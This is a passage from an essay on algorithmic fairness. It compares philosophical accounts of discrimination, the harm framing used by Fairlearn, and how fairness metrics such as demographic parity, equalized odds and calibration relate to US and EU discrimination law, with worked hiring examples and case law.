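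Eidelson (2015) would explain it by disrespect. The employer gave her interests less weight because she was a woman, and her sex was no reason to do so. Deborah Hellman would explain it by what the act expresses. In her view, distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans them, which requires both a message that they are worth less and enough power to put them down. The message depends on history and convention, so the employer need not intend it. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, adds that how the victim feels makes no difference on Hellman's account.

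The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who has defended a harm-based account, replies that if the firing truly harmed nobody, the employer showed a bad character but did nothing impermissible. Many people will find that hard to accept. Another possible reply is that losing the job was a harm, even though her life improved overall. But some disadvantage is part of what "discrimination" means, so this reply makes every case of discrimination at least somewhat wrong by definition, including refusing a driving licence to someone who cannot see, an example from *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020).

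The harm account better explains why discrimination against some groups seems worse than discrimination against others. Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off, and counts the small contributions that many separate acts make to a group's disadvantage. Critics object that one employer's contribution is too small to matter. That objection is weaker for software, because hundreds of employers may rely on the same model.

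Accounts based on attitudes are harder to apply to software, since a model has no attitude towards the people it scores. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, concludes that this is one reason such accounts transfer badly from human to algorithmic decision-makers. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness* tries to make Eidelson's account work for software by asking whether a decision rests on a generalisation that gives evidence the wrong weight.

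Hellman's account needs less adjustment. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, the label was demeaning even though nobody had chosen it. Fairlearn counts such labels as representational harms, so the term "harm" already covers much of what concerns Hellman. But this usage broadens "harm", as Corvi and colleagues do, to include what an output expresses as well as what it does to people.

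Two other positions fit the harm framing well. Sophia Moreau argues that someone who unintentionally and unjustifiably disadvantages a group can still be negligent, and that this negligence is a failure to treat the group's interests as equally important. On that view, a company that never checked how its hiring tool affected women could wrong them through carelessness, so measuring effects would be part of treating people with respect. Eidelson doesn't regard unintended unequal effects as discrimination in the moral sense, but he accepts that the law may have good reasons to limit them. If he is right, much of AI fairness concerns something other than discrimination, as Fairlearn's maintainers also hold.

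Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, raise a more practical objection. Following the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, they define a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as morally indefensible treatment. A justified redundancy harms the employee without wronging her. Conversely, if a hiring algorithm unjustly rejects a man because of a protected characteristic, but he already prefers another company's offer, the algorithm's owner has wronged him but perhaps not harmed him.

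Diberardino and colleagues worry that writers who call wrongs "harms" may understate what companies owe the victims. A harm may be nobody's fault, but a wrong gives the victim a claim against whoever is responsible. This is a fair criticism of any assessment that lists harms but not who must deal with them. But Diberardino and colleagues push the distinction too far when they say that the care-management score also wronged the white patients it favoured. Those patients gained places, and it is hard to see what claim they have.

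Even Lippert-Rasmussen no longer expects a single account to succeed. *Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) finds that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain familiar cases of direct discrimination. Developers therefore have no settled theory to apply. Harm is the easiest of the three to look for in data, so it is a good place to start. But finding no harm in the data doesn't prove that a system is fair, just as the absence of rejected applicants did not clear the employer in *Feryn*.

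### What developers can measure

The contrast between measurable effects and hidden intent is less sharp than it looks, because a development team can know its own reasons better than any court can. Its members chose the data and wrote the emails. They will often find that nobody had a discriminatory reason, but they still have to look at the effects.

Measuring those effects is harder than the argument suggests. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, such as teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status, from the numbers people use to measure it. The two can differ even for something as simple as height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so anyone who relied on those figures would overestimate the height difference between the sexes.

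The stakes are higher with COMPAS, software US courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Suppose that in each of two districts, 300 out of 1,000 people reoffend. Police arrest 240 of the 300 in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 150 in the second. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 600 people who reoffend.

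An auditor who relied on arrest records would conclude that this tool wrongly flagged 60 of 760 people in the first district (8%) and 150 of 850 in the second (18%). The audit would suggest that the tool harms people in the second district, even though it made no mistakes. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would pass the same audit, even though it would flag 90 more people in the heavily patrolled district than in the other.

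Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is a contested construct, and that debating it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

Buyl and De Bie add two practical limits. Companies often lack data on traits such as race or sexual orientation, partly because people don't trust them with it. Companies also look only for problems they have thought of. One technology worker told researchers that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

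Closing a measured gap can also make people worse off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off. A developer who treats the gap as the harm may therefore do damage by closing it. This supports Fairlearn's advice to identify the harm before choosing a metric.

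Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measure gives consistent results and whether it captures what it is supposed to capture, rather than giving up measurement. Fairlearn's guide divides the second check into seven parts, including whether the numbers look plausible, whether they agree with established measures, and how using them changes the world. Wallach co-wrote both *Measurement and Fairness* and the Fairlearn whitepaper, so some of the framing's supporters share these doubts about measurement. The premise is defensible in the weaker form that developers can measure some effects if they state and test their assumptions.

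### Whether "harm" is any clearer than "bias"

Replacing an ambiguous word with "harm" helps only if "harm" is clearer. Shelby and colleagues observe that researchers use different terms for similar harms, which makes it hard for people working on the same systems to communicate. Diberardino and colleagues found that most articles about algorithmic harm never define the word. Those that do usually adopt Feinberg's definition, which has problems. For example, if one injury prevents a worse one, the victim is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the injury doesn't count as a harm under a simple comparison.

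"Fairness" has the same problem, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had flagged Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue that the dispute was bitter partly because it was unclear how each side was judging fairness.

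Talking about harm would have helped a little. ProPublica's side would have had to say that Black defendants who posed no danger were more likely to be treated as dangerous and might lose their liberty. The score's defenders would have had to explain who would suffer if the same score meant different things for different groups. The two sides could still have disagreed about which harm was worse.

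A 2020 survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, *Language (Technology) is Power*, points to a better defence of the harm framing. They reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many gave vague or inconsistent reasons for their concern. They recommended that researchers explain which system behaviours are harmful, to whom, and why. An engineer can answer those questions while using the word "bias", and gains very little by writing "potential allocation harm" without answering them.

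### Whether developers give up enforceable rights

Few people dispute that the law covers only some harms and some groups. The objection to defining unfairness by harm is that a finding of harm usually can't get a victim the remedy that a discrimination claim can. If developers stop using legal concepts, their work may become less useful to the people it is meant to protect.

Xiang and Raji therefore want technical and legal definitions of fairness to align, for two reasons. Developers have more incentive to adopt a measure if judges and agencies would accept it as evidence. Developers also need to know that correcting for bias won't itself be unlawful. Some computer scientists read the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci* as a threat to such corrections. Xiang and Raji note that other scholars read it more narrowly, because the firefighters in that case had spent considerable time and money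 preparing for the test that the city discarded.

Xiang and Raji also want lawmakers to learn from engineers. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they did not use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. They point out that an algorithm may still have a causal connection with an unequal result even if it doesn't use such data. Lawmakers are more likely to understand this if an engineer can explain it in terms lawmakers use.

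Fairlearn's maintainers could reply that their choice of words doesn't take away anyone's rights, since a claimant's lawyer can use a table of selection rates whatever its title. That is true, but selection rates are relevant only to the first step of a disparate impact claim, and a team that looked only for harm might never record the evidence for the other two steps. It is sensible for developers to look for harm in every system and add a legal analysis wherever a discrimination statute might apply. Xiang and Raji could accept this, since they agree that research on areas outside current law can start a debate about new protections.

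Legislators could also base legal rights directly on harm. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2024) proposes combining assessments of algorithmic systems with disclosure duties and individual rights. Harm would then need a legal definition, and judges would face many of the ambiguities that philosophers and engineers have not resolved.

### Power, and harms that fall on everyone

Some critics think harm and discrimination are both too narrow. In the 2019 article "Where Fairness Fails", Anna Lauren Hoffmann argues that fairness research has inherited three weaknesses from discrimination law: it looks for individual culprits, considers one kind of disadvantage at a time, and focuses on a limited set of goods. She argues that it therefore neglects the hierarchy that makes some people advantaged and others disadvantaged.

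Fairlearn's approach avoids some of this. It doesn't require a culprit, it covers combinations of groups, and it includes representational harms, which go beyond jobs and loans. But it still directs attention mostly to people who lose out rather than to those who gain.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show how a formal definition can protect the status quo. They consider fairness criteria based on merit, meaning whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. Let $M$ stand for a person's merit, $A$ for the person's group, and $W = 1$ for a decision to select that person. One common criterion, predictive parity, requires that

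$$E[M \mid W = 1, A = a] = E[M \mid W = 1] \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

This criterion requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit, $M$. Suppose an employer can predict perfectly who would be profitable to hire, and hires exactly those people. If $M$ is 1 for a profitable worker and 0 for anyone else, the average among those hired is 1 in every group, so the employer satisfies the criterion. This is true even if, because poor districts have worse schools, the employer hires half of the applicants from rich districts and a tenth of those from poor ones.

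Kasy and Abebe recommend studying how an algorithm changes inequality across the whole population, including inequality within groups. They also ask who gets to choose the algorithm's objective. To examine that choice, they infer from a system's decisions how much weight it implicitly gives each person's welfare. For example, if a hospital offers a place to a patient who would gain one healthy month instead of one who would gain three, it acts as if the first patient's welfare counted at least three times as much as the second's.

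A harm assessment would do better than predictive parity in the hiring example, because it could count the lost jobs in poor districts as an allocation harm. But it could still leave the employer's goal unquestioned. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have detained people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit.

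Narayanan raises a similar problem about hiring software that may not work. When journalists tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, the same candidate scored much higher with a bookshelf in the background. He argues that such tools demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if the tools treat every group alike. An assessor following Fairlearn's four steps would not have to identify a harm that falls equally on everyone. Narayanan adds that employers use these tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the burden falls mainly on poorer people. An assessor who studied only one employer's system would not see that.

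Some harms also need a remedy other than equal error rates across groups. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and those people had no proper way to appeal, which equal error rates would not have fixed. The scandal led the government to resign in 2021.

Johnson's *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) compares dealing with harms one at a time to whac-a-mole, where the moles keep popping back up. Fairlearn's maintainers accept part of this criticism. Their guide warns against assuming that the best solution is technical, and Weerts and colleagues allow for a decision not to deploy a system. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. He also credits public pressure over unfair algorithms with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener biased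 against women.

The critics are right that a harm assessment often starts too late, after a company has decided what it wants to predict. Assessors could begin by asking who wants the system and why, which would improve the assessment without requiring developers to abandon the idea of harm.

### Whether the framing suits companies

A sceptic might suspect that technology companies prefer to talk about harm because "discrimination" sounds like an admission of illegal conduct. The companies' involvement is well documented. Fairlearn began at Microsoft, and its style guide draws on work by Microsoft's Aether Fairness Working Group. Crawford and Wallach, who helped develop the harm categories, worked at Microsoft Research. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy has eleven authors, eight of whom listed a Google affiliation.

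The motive is conjecture, because Fairlearn's guides give different reasons for the choice of words, and a plausible motive is not evidence that anyone acted on it. Drafts, legal advice or testimony from people who took part could settle the matter. The framing also may not protect companies. It covers more groups and more effects than the law does, and a cautious company lawyer might not want a written list of the people a product could hurt.

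Company employees also helped write some of the criticism. Wallach, for example, co-wrote the survey with Blodgett and others that urged researchers to pay more attention to power.

There is better evidence that companies have used fairness work in general. Narayanan describes sellers of hiring software who promote their bias audits but don't let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. Those audits mostly concern discrimination, and businesses have a strong incentive to avoid liability for it. So companies can benefit from the legal vocabulary too.

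Diberardino and colleagues raise a stronger concern than the suspicion about motives, because theirs does not depend on what the motives were. If "harm" suggests a weaker duty than "wrong" or "discrimination", companies benefit from the word even if the people who chose it meant well.

### What the US retreat from disparate impact shows

The federal changes of 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. For example, a lender's model for car loans might reject far more Black applicants than white ones without good reason. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new rule took effect, the lender's legal advice needed revising, but the model did the same damage to Black applicants as before, so an assessment of harm would not have changed. Equating fairness with compliance would imply that the model became fairer when the rule took effect.

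The applicants nevertheless lost regulators' support for a legal claim, and calling what happened to them a "harm" can't replace that support. The groups challenging the rule are relying on a statute to restore it. A company can also drop a voluntary harm assessment at least as easily as a test it runs for fear of lawsuits.

The retreat also complicates Xiang and Raji's call for alignment, since developers would have to decide which law to align with. Federal agencies now reject much of disparate impact, while Illinois forbids employers from using AI that has discriminatory effects. Developers can avoid that choice while they assess harms, but not once they act on the findings. Given the Office of Legal Counsel's position on racial balancing, an employer that changes a model to reduce a racial gap could face a legal challenge even if its engineers call the gap an allocation harm.

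What companies do next would be better evidence. If those that test for harm continue while those that test for compliance stop, the harm framing will have protected people when the law did not. If both stop, the critics will have good grounds for saying that companies had been testing mainly because of the threat of enforcement.

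## How fairness criteria differ from legal tests

A company that tests its hiring model will probably report the results using one or more fairness criteria. Its lawyers and any rejected applicant's lawyers may then treat the same figures as evidence. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) catalogues these criteria, most of which compare groups on how often the model selects people, how often it errs, or what its scores mean.

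### Three criteria and one model

Demographic parity is the condition that every group has the same selection rate. Equalized odds compares selection rates only among people who have the same true answer. With $h(X)$ for the model's label, $Y$ for the true answer and $A$ for the sensitive feature, it requires

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0,1 \text{ and every group } a.$$

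When $y=1$, the quantity is the true positive rate, which in hiring is the share of qualified applicants the model advances. When $y=0$, it is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants the model advances.

Calibration concerns scores. Many classifiers first compute a score $S$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that $Y$ is 1, and then select everyone above a cut-off. The score is calibrated within groups if

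$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } a.$$

Among applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70% of the men and 70% of the women should turn out to be qualified.

In a variation on the hiring example, the company's records label 300 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women as qualified. The model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

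| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Labelled qualified | 300 | 100 |
| Qualified and advanced | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Unqualified and advanced | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| All advanced | 300 (50%) | 140 (35%) |
| Qualified share of those advanced | 80% | 57% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. The reason is visible if we write a group's selection rate in terms of $p$, the share of its members who are qualified:

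$$\text{selection rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p).$$

Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives $(0.80 - 0.20) \times (0.50 - 0.25) = 0.15$, the 15-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only if the two groups have the same share of qualified people or the model advances qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

The last row of the table, the closest equivalent of calibration for a yes-or-no label, is also unequal. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that a score can be calibrated within groups and also have balanced errors only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the model predicts perfectly. The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score, was partly between people who prioritized calibration and people who prioritized balanced errors.

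Someone therefore has to choose a fairness criterion, and the choice involves a view about the labels, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. People who insist on demographic parity either distrust the labels or think they record an injustice that the model should not repeat, while people who are satisfied with equalized odds accept the labels as a good reason for unequal results.

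### What a court would still ask

Suppose a woman sues a company whose model rejected her, and the company answers that the model satisfies equalized odds. A US court would probably treat that as relevant but would need to know several other things.

The first issue is which people to compare. Her lawyer would compare all the women who applied with all the men, which gives 0.70. The company would prefer to compare only qualified applicants, which gives 1.00. The company has some legal support, because the Supreme Court said in *Wards Cove* that the usual comparison is with the qualified population in the relevant labour market. But if the company's own disputed label decides who is qualified, the comparison assumes what the company has to prove. The right population may also include people who never applied. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about height and weight requirements for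 prison guards, the Court accepted national figures because the requirements might have discouraged people from applying. A fairness criterion computed only on applicants cannot detect that effect.

The claimant must also identify the practice that caused the gap, and the cut-off may matter as much as the model. Suppose the company kept the same scoring but lowered the cut-off, so that the model advanced 95% of qualified applicants and 50% of unqualified ones in each group. Equalized odds would still hold, but the selection rates would be 72.5% for men and 61.3% for women. The ratio would be 0.84, above the 80% level below which US agencies usually flag a gap.

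Equal error rates also depend on who was labelled "qualified". Suppose managers underrated women, and 50 of the 300 women labelled unqualified could do the job well. If the model advances these 50 at the same 20% rate as the other women with that label, it advances 10 of them. In total, it advances 90 of the 150 women who could do the job, or 60%, compared with 80% of the capable men. The company would report equal error rates even though the model turned away capable women twice as often as capable men.

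Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make a similar point about COMPAS. They argue that because arrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts arrests less accurately may be no worse at predicting what judges care about. Employers have a more basic problem because they often have no label at all. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, worked with InfoJobs, a European recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates. The company's team asked for transparent rules on when a candidate counts as qualified, since nobody can compute a true positive rate without them.

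Even with perfect labels, the court would have to consider whether the company's use of the score is justified. Error rates are relevant to that question, because a score that cannot distinguish good candidates from bad ones is hard to defend. But equal error rates do not show that the job requires what the score measures. They also describe only the model the company chose, so they do not show whether another model would have served the company as well with a smaller gap.

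A model can also violate every criterion above and still be lawful if the employer has a good justification. He and colleagues conclude that European courts can find discrimination where a fairness metric shows none, or accept a disadvantage that a metric flags.

### Legal words with technical meanings

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. Xiang and Raji list terms from US law whose meanings machine-learning researchers changed, often without noticing. The table gives the main ones.

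| Term | Common technical use | In US law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A correlation between group membership and outcomes or errors, which an algorithm can remove | Conduct that a statute forbids in a particular area of life, which a claimant must prove |
| Protected class | A recorded trait such as race, sex or age, often a minority group | A trait that a statute names, including ones that data often lack, such as disability or pregnancy; usually protects majorities too |
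| Affirmative action | Equal selection rates, or any explicit use of demographic data | A deliberate policy to help an under-represented group, lawful only within narrow limits |
| Disparate treatment | Use of the protected trait as an input | Intentionally worse treatment because of the trait |
| Procedural fairness | Use of acceptable input features | A fair process around the decision, including ways to contest it |

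The first row explains why an engineer might promise to "remove discrimination" from a model, as some papers do. A lawyer would find the phrase odd, because no change to a model can settle whether an employer had a good enough reason for using it. Xiang and Raji slightly overstate the role of motive when they say that the statutes define discrimination primarily through motive, intent and causation. That describes disparate treatment well, but the employer in *Griggs* lost without any finding of a bad motive.

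Of the terms Xiang and Raji discuss, affirmative action has dated the most. When they wrote, US universities could not use racial quotas or award fixed points for race, but could consider race as one of many factors in judging an individual. Universities had responded by being vague about how much race counted. Xiang and Raji pointed out that developers who copied this approach would have to either be opaque about how they used race or not use it, and fairness researchers object to both. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected the race-conscious admissions systems at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so there is now even less in university admissions for developers to copy.

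Equating disparate treatment with the use of a variable is the most consequential of these changes. It is partly right, since an employer who scores women lower because they are women has intentionally treated them differently, as with the pension contributions in *Manhart*. But a model's inputs can't show what anyone intended. An employer can deliberately exclude women by choosing a neutral-looking feature, and the model would pass the technical test if it never received the applicant's sex. Conversely, an auditor who uses applicants' sex to calculate selection rates has not treated anybody worse.

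Ferrara still uses the legal terms "Disparate Impact" for unequal outcomes and "Disparate Treatment" for a process in which a model's reasoning depends on group membership.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reversed the words in the legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" to name the technical concepts. They used "treatment disparity" for a model that formally treats groups differently, and "impact disparity" for outcomes that differ between groups. They chose separate terms because a method can satisfy the technical conditions and still fail the legal and ethical ones. They observed that disparate treatment is illegal by definition, whereas the legal status of treatment disparity is open to debate.

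Their paper gives a good reason to have both terms. It examines methods that use the sensitive feature during training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Developers hoped these methods would narrow the gap in outcomes without treating anyone differently by sex or race.

Lipton and colleagues tested one of these methods on invented hiring data. In the data, past employers had hired on experience alone, women averaged about 5 years of experience and men about 11, and women tended to have longer hair. The resulting model did not use applicants' sex as an input, but it nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

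Employers would be unlikely to knowingly give a hiring model data on hair, so the researchers also tested the method on records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. When they applied the method, 43 people lost their places, including five women whose other features looked more typical of men.

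If the other columns in a dataset completely reveal someone's sex, a model without a column for sex can do anything that a model with one could do. Lipton and colleagues argue that the law should treat both models with equal suspicion. That seems right when the developers know what the model is doing, because they could otherwise evade the rule by deleting the column for sex and keeping its substitutes.

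### Separate cut-offs and *Ricci*

A more open way to equalise selection rates is to set a different cut-off for each group. In the example, the company advances 440 people, so equal rates would mean 264 men and 176 women. It would lower the cut-off for women until 36 more advanced and raise it for men until 36 fewer did.

Lipton and colleagues prove that using a separate cut-off for each group is the most accurate way to achieve equal selection rates, assuming the scores are correct probabilities. For any fixed number of places in a group, a company makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the members most likely to be qualified, as a cut-off does. Separate cut-offs also keep the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place for having short hair. On the admissions data, they made the selection rates almost equal with less than a 1% loss of accuracy compared with the other method.

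They still have a drawback. The model rejected only 20 women labelled qualified, so at least 16 of the 36 extra women would be labelled "unqualified". Whether that matters depends on how much one trusts the label.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a machine-learning score is such a test, but a score that ranks job applicants looks very much like one. Using a different cut-off for each group, the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity in hiring, is therefore probably illegal. The ban covers only employment, so the general rules on disparate treatment apply to lenders and landlords instead.

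*Ricci v. DeStefano* arose from exams that the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held in 2003 for firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates. Based on the results, the city could not have promoted any Black candidates to the posts then vacant. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

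In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that the city had made a decision based on race, and that avoiding disparate impact liability could excuse this only if the city had a strong basis in evidence that it would have been liable. A large statistical gap alone was far from enough. The city would have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparate impact.

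Like New Haven, an employer that relies on a fairness metric alone to justify discarding results has evidence for only the first part of a disparate impact claim.

Pauline Kim and other scholars think *Ricci* leaves room for most corrections to algorithms. The judgment supports this narrower reading, since it allows employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A company that revises its model for next year's applicants is doing something similar, while one that reruns this year's selection after telling people they have advanced is more like New Haven.

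Deborah Hellman has argued that some uses of race inside an algorithm, such as learning which other traits predict well for which groups, are not necessarily disparate treatment. The Supreme Court has not adopted that argument, and the Office of Legal Counsel's position on racial balancing weighs against it. An employer that follows the narrower reading of *Ricci* has a good argument but could still lose in court.

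### Europe and the limits of automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and national courts and concluded that European discrimination law sets no numerical threshold that a model has to meet. Judges decide case by case whom the disputed rule affects, which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage must be, and what evidence to admit. The paper calls this approach "contextual equality".

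The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper makes two claims. The first is that fairness can't be automated, because a program needs fixed thresholds and the courts don't supply them. The second is that it shouldn't be, because a developer who picks a threshold takes over a political decision that belongs to judges and legislators. This second claim would still apply even if software became good at predicting judgments. Wachter and colleagues do want systems to produce statistics automatically, as an early warning for companies and as evidence for courts.

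Two cases show why a threshold would be of little help. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but this ratio of 0.89 does not establish where the line is. In *YS v NK* (2020), an Austrian measure cut large pensions, and most of those affected were men. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, reasoned that men were over-represented because they had earned more and held more management posts. She suggested that a disadvantage is easier to justify if it does not make existing inequality worse. A fairness metric would give the same result for an equally large gap against women.

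#### Two tests in the case law, and a third

When European judges do use statistics, their reasoning contains two implicit tests, according to Wachter and colleagues. Under the first, which is another form of demographic parity, a protected group is at a disadvantage if it makes up a larger share of the people who lose out than of the people who benefit. In the hiring example, women are 46.4% of those rejected (260 of 560) and 31.8% of those advanced (140 of 440), so the model fails this test.

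The second test, called negative dominance, is harder for a claimant to meet. The protected group must be a majority of those who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. The women in the example make up less than half of the rejected applicants, so they would have no case under this test, despite the 15-point gap.

The negative dominance test grew out of early sex discrimination cases in which men and women were present in roughly equal numbers, and it fails badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that disadvantages all 10 Black employees. The company could escape the test by also disadvantaging just 10 of the white employees. They rightly urge courts to abandon the test, because it gives smaller groups less protection.

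They propose to build on the first test by applying it within groups of similar people. Let $R$ stand for some set of attributes, such as a qualification. Conditional demographic disparity exists if, among people with attributes $R$,

$$\frac{\text{protected people who lose out}}{\text{all who lose out}} > \frac{\text{protected people who benefit}}{\text{all who benefit}}.$$

In the University of California, Berkeley, admissions data, the disparity against women disappears after conditioning on department. In the published figures for six departments, women were 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. Averaging women's shares within each department, weighted by its number of applicants, gives 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted.

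It disappears in the hiring example as well. Women are 25% of both those advanced and those rejected among applicants labelled qualified, and 50% of both among the other applicants. This happens because conditioning on the true answer turns the measure into equalized odds, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The whole case then depends on whether the court accepts the label as a fair basis for comparison.

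Grazioso and colleagues compare the choice of what to condition on to the legal question of objective justification. They warn that conditioning on a proxy for the protected trait can hide the disparity. The same concern applies to conditioning on department in the Berkeley case. Women may have chosen freely where to apply, but the university decided how many places each department had. Someone who thinks the university needs to justify that allocation would not want to condition on department.

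Wachter and colleagues accept that judges must choose the conditions $R$, and they say their measure describes the size of a gap and is not a pass-or-fail test. Within those limits it is a sensible standard, as long as both sides see the figures with and without the conditions, because otherwise the party that picks $R$ can decide much of the case.

#### Corrections under EU law

European courts also limit how a company may close a gap between groups. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues compare setting a separate cut-off for each group to using quotas, which the Court of Justice has treated strictly. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer could still favour a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson*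 (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that put less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better qualified ones.

A lower cut-off for women applies automatically and, on its face, favours women with lower scores, so it looks closer to *Abrahamsson* than to *Marschall*. The company's best answer would be that the scores understate women's qualifications, so that a woman with 0.55 is as well qualified as a man with 0.60. That is a factual claim about measurement error, and the company would need evidence for it beyond the gap in selection rates.

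The easiest way to satisfy demographic parity would be to advance only 210 men, so that both rates are 35%. Some fairness algorithms similarly lower the favoured group's rate, and Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out that this conflicts with EU case law. The Court has held that, until legislators restore equal treatment by other means, the disadvantaged group must get what the favoured group has. In *Cresco* (2019), where Austrian law gave only members of certain churches a holiday on Good Friday, a private employer had to extend the benefit to other workers instead of withdrawing it.

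### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Wachter and colleagues expected direct discrimination to be rare in automated systems. Most claims would then fall under the rules on indirect discrimination, which allow an employer to offer a justification. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth disagree, and Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues discuss their argument at length.

In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Only women can be pregnant, so the Court treated pregnancy as inseparable from sex, even though not every woman is pregnant. Amazon developed and later abandoned a résumé screener that marked down graduates of women's colleges. Going to a women's college is nearly as closely tied to sex as pregnancy is. If a court agreed and found direct discrimination, the employer could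 not defend the model by showing that it predicted well, because EU law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination.

Adams-Prassl and his co-authors extend the argument to systems that have no such obvious feature. They find it hard to deny that a face recognition system's failures depend causally on race and sex, even if neither is an input, when the system fails much more often for darker-skinned women.

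The argument is strong for women's colleges and weaker for face recognition. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender required extra identity checks for people born outside the EU, and the Court held that this was not direct discrimination because country of birth does not determine ethnic origin. Dark skin in a photograph is more closely tied to race than a birthplace is, but many failures also depend on lighting and camera quality, and some lighter-skinned users would fail too. If a causal link alone were enough, almost every case of indirect discrimination would count as direct, and the separate rules on justification would rarely apply.

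Group metrics do little to resolve this dispute. Suppose that 5 of the 400 women who applied had attended a women's college and the model rejected all 5 for that reason. Advancing them would raise the women's selection rate by only 1.25 percentage points. An auditor would probably dismiss that difference as noise, but each of the five could have a legal claim over a rejection the company cannot justify. To find such rejections, an auditor has to examine which features the model uses and how.

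### What metrics contribute as evidence

Metrics let lawyers graph a disparate impact case. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) put the gap between groups on one axis and the model's error on the other. The three steps of the legal test then concern the size of the gap, the model's performance, and whether another model has a smaller gap and no more error. The graph shows why one number can't decide a case, though courts also consider evidence that doesn't fit on it, such as whether the model predicts anything the job requires.

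Evidence of unequal performance can also help a claimant who knows nothing about the model. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed indirect discrimination based on her experience and published research on face recognition in general, so the university had to disprove it. In 2023 the Institute accepted that the university had done so, based on evidence about the particular software.

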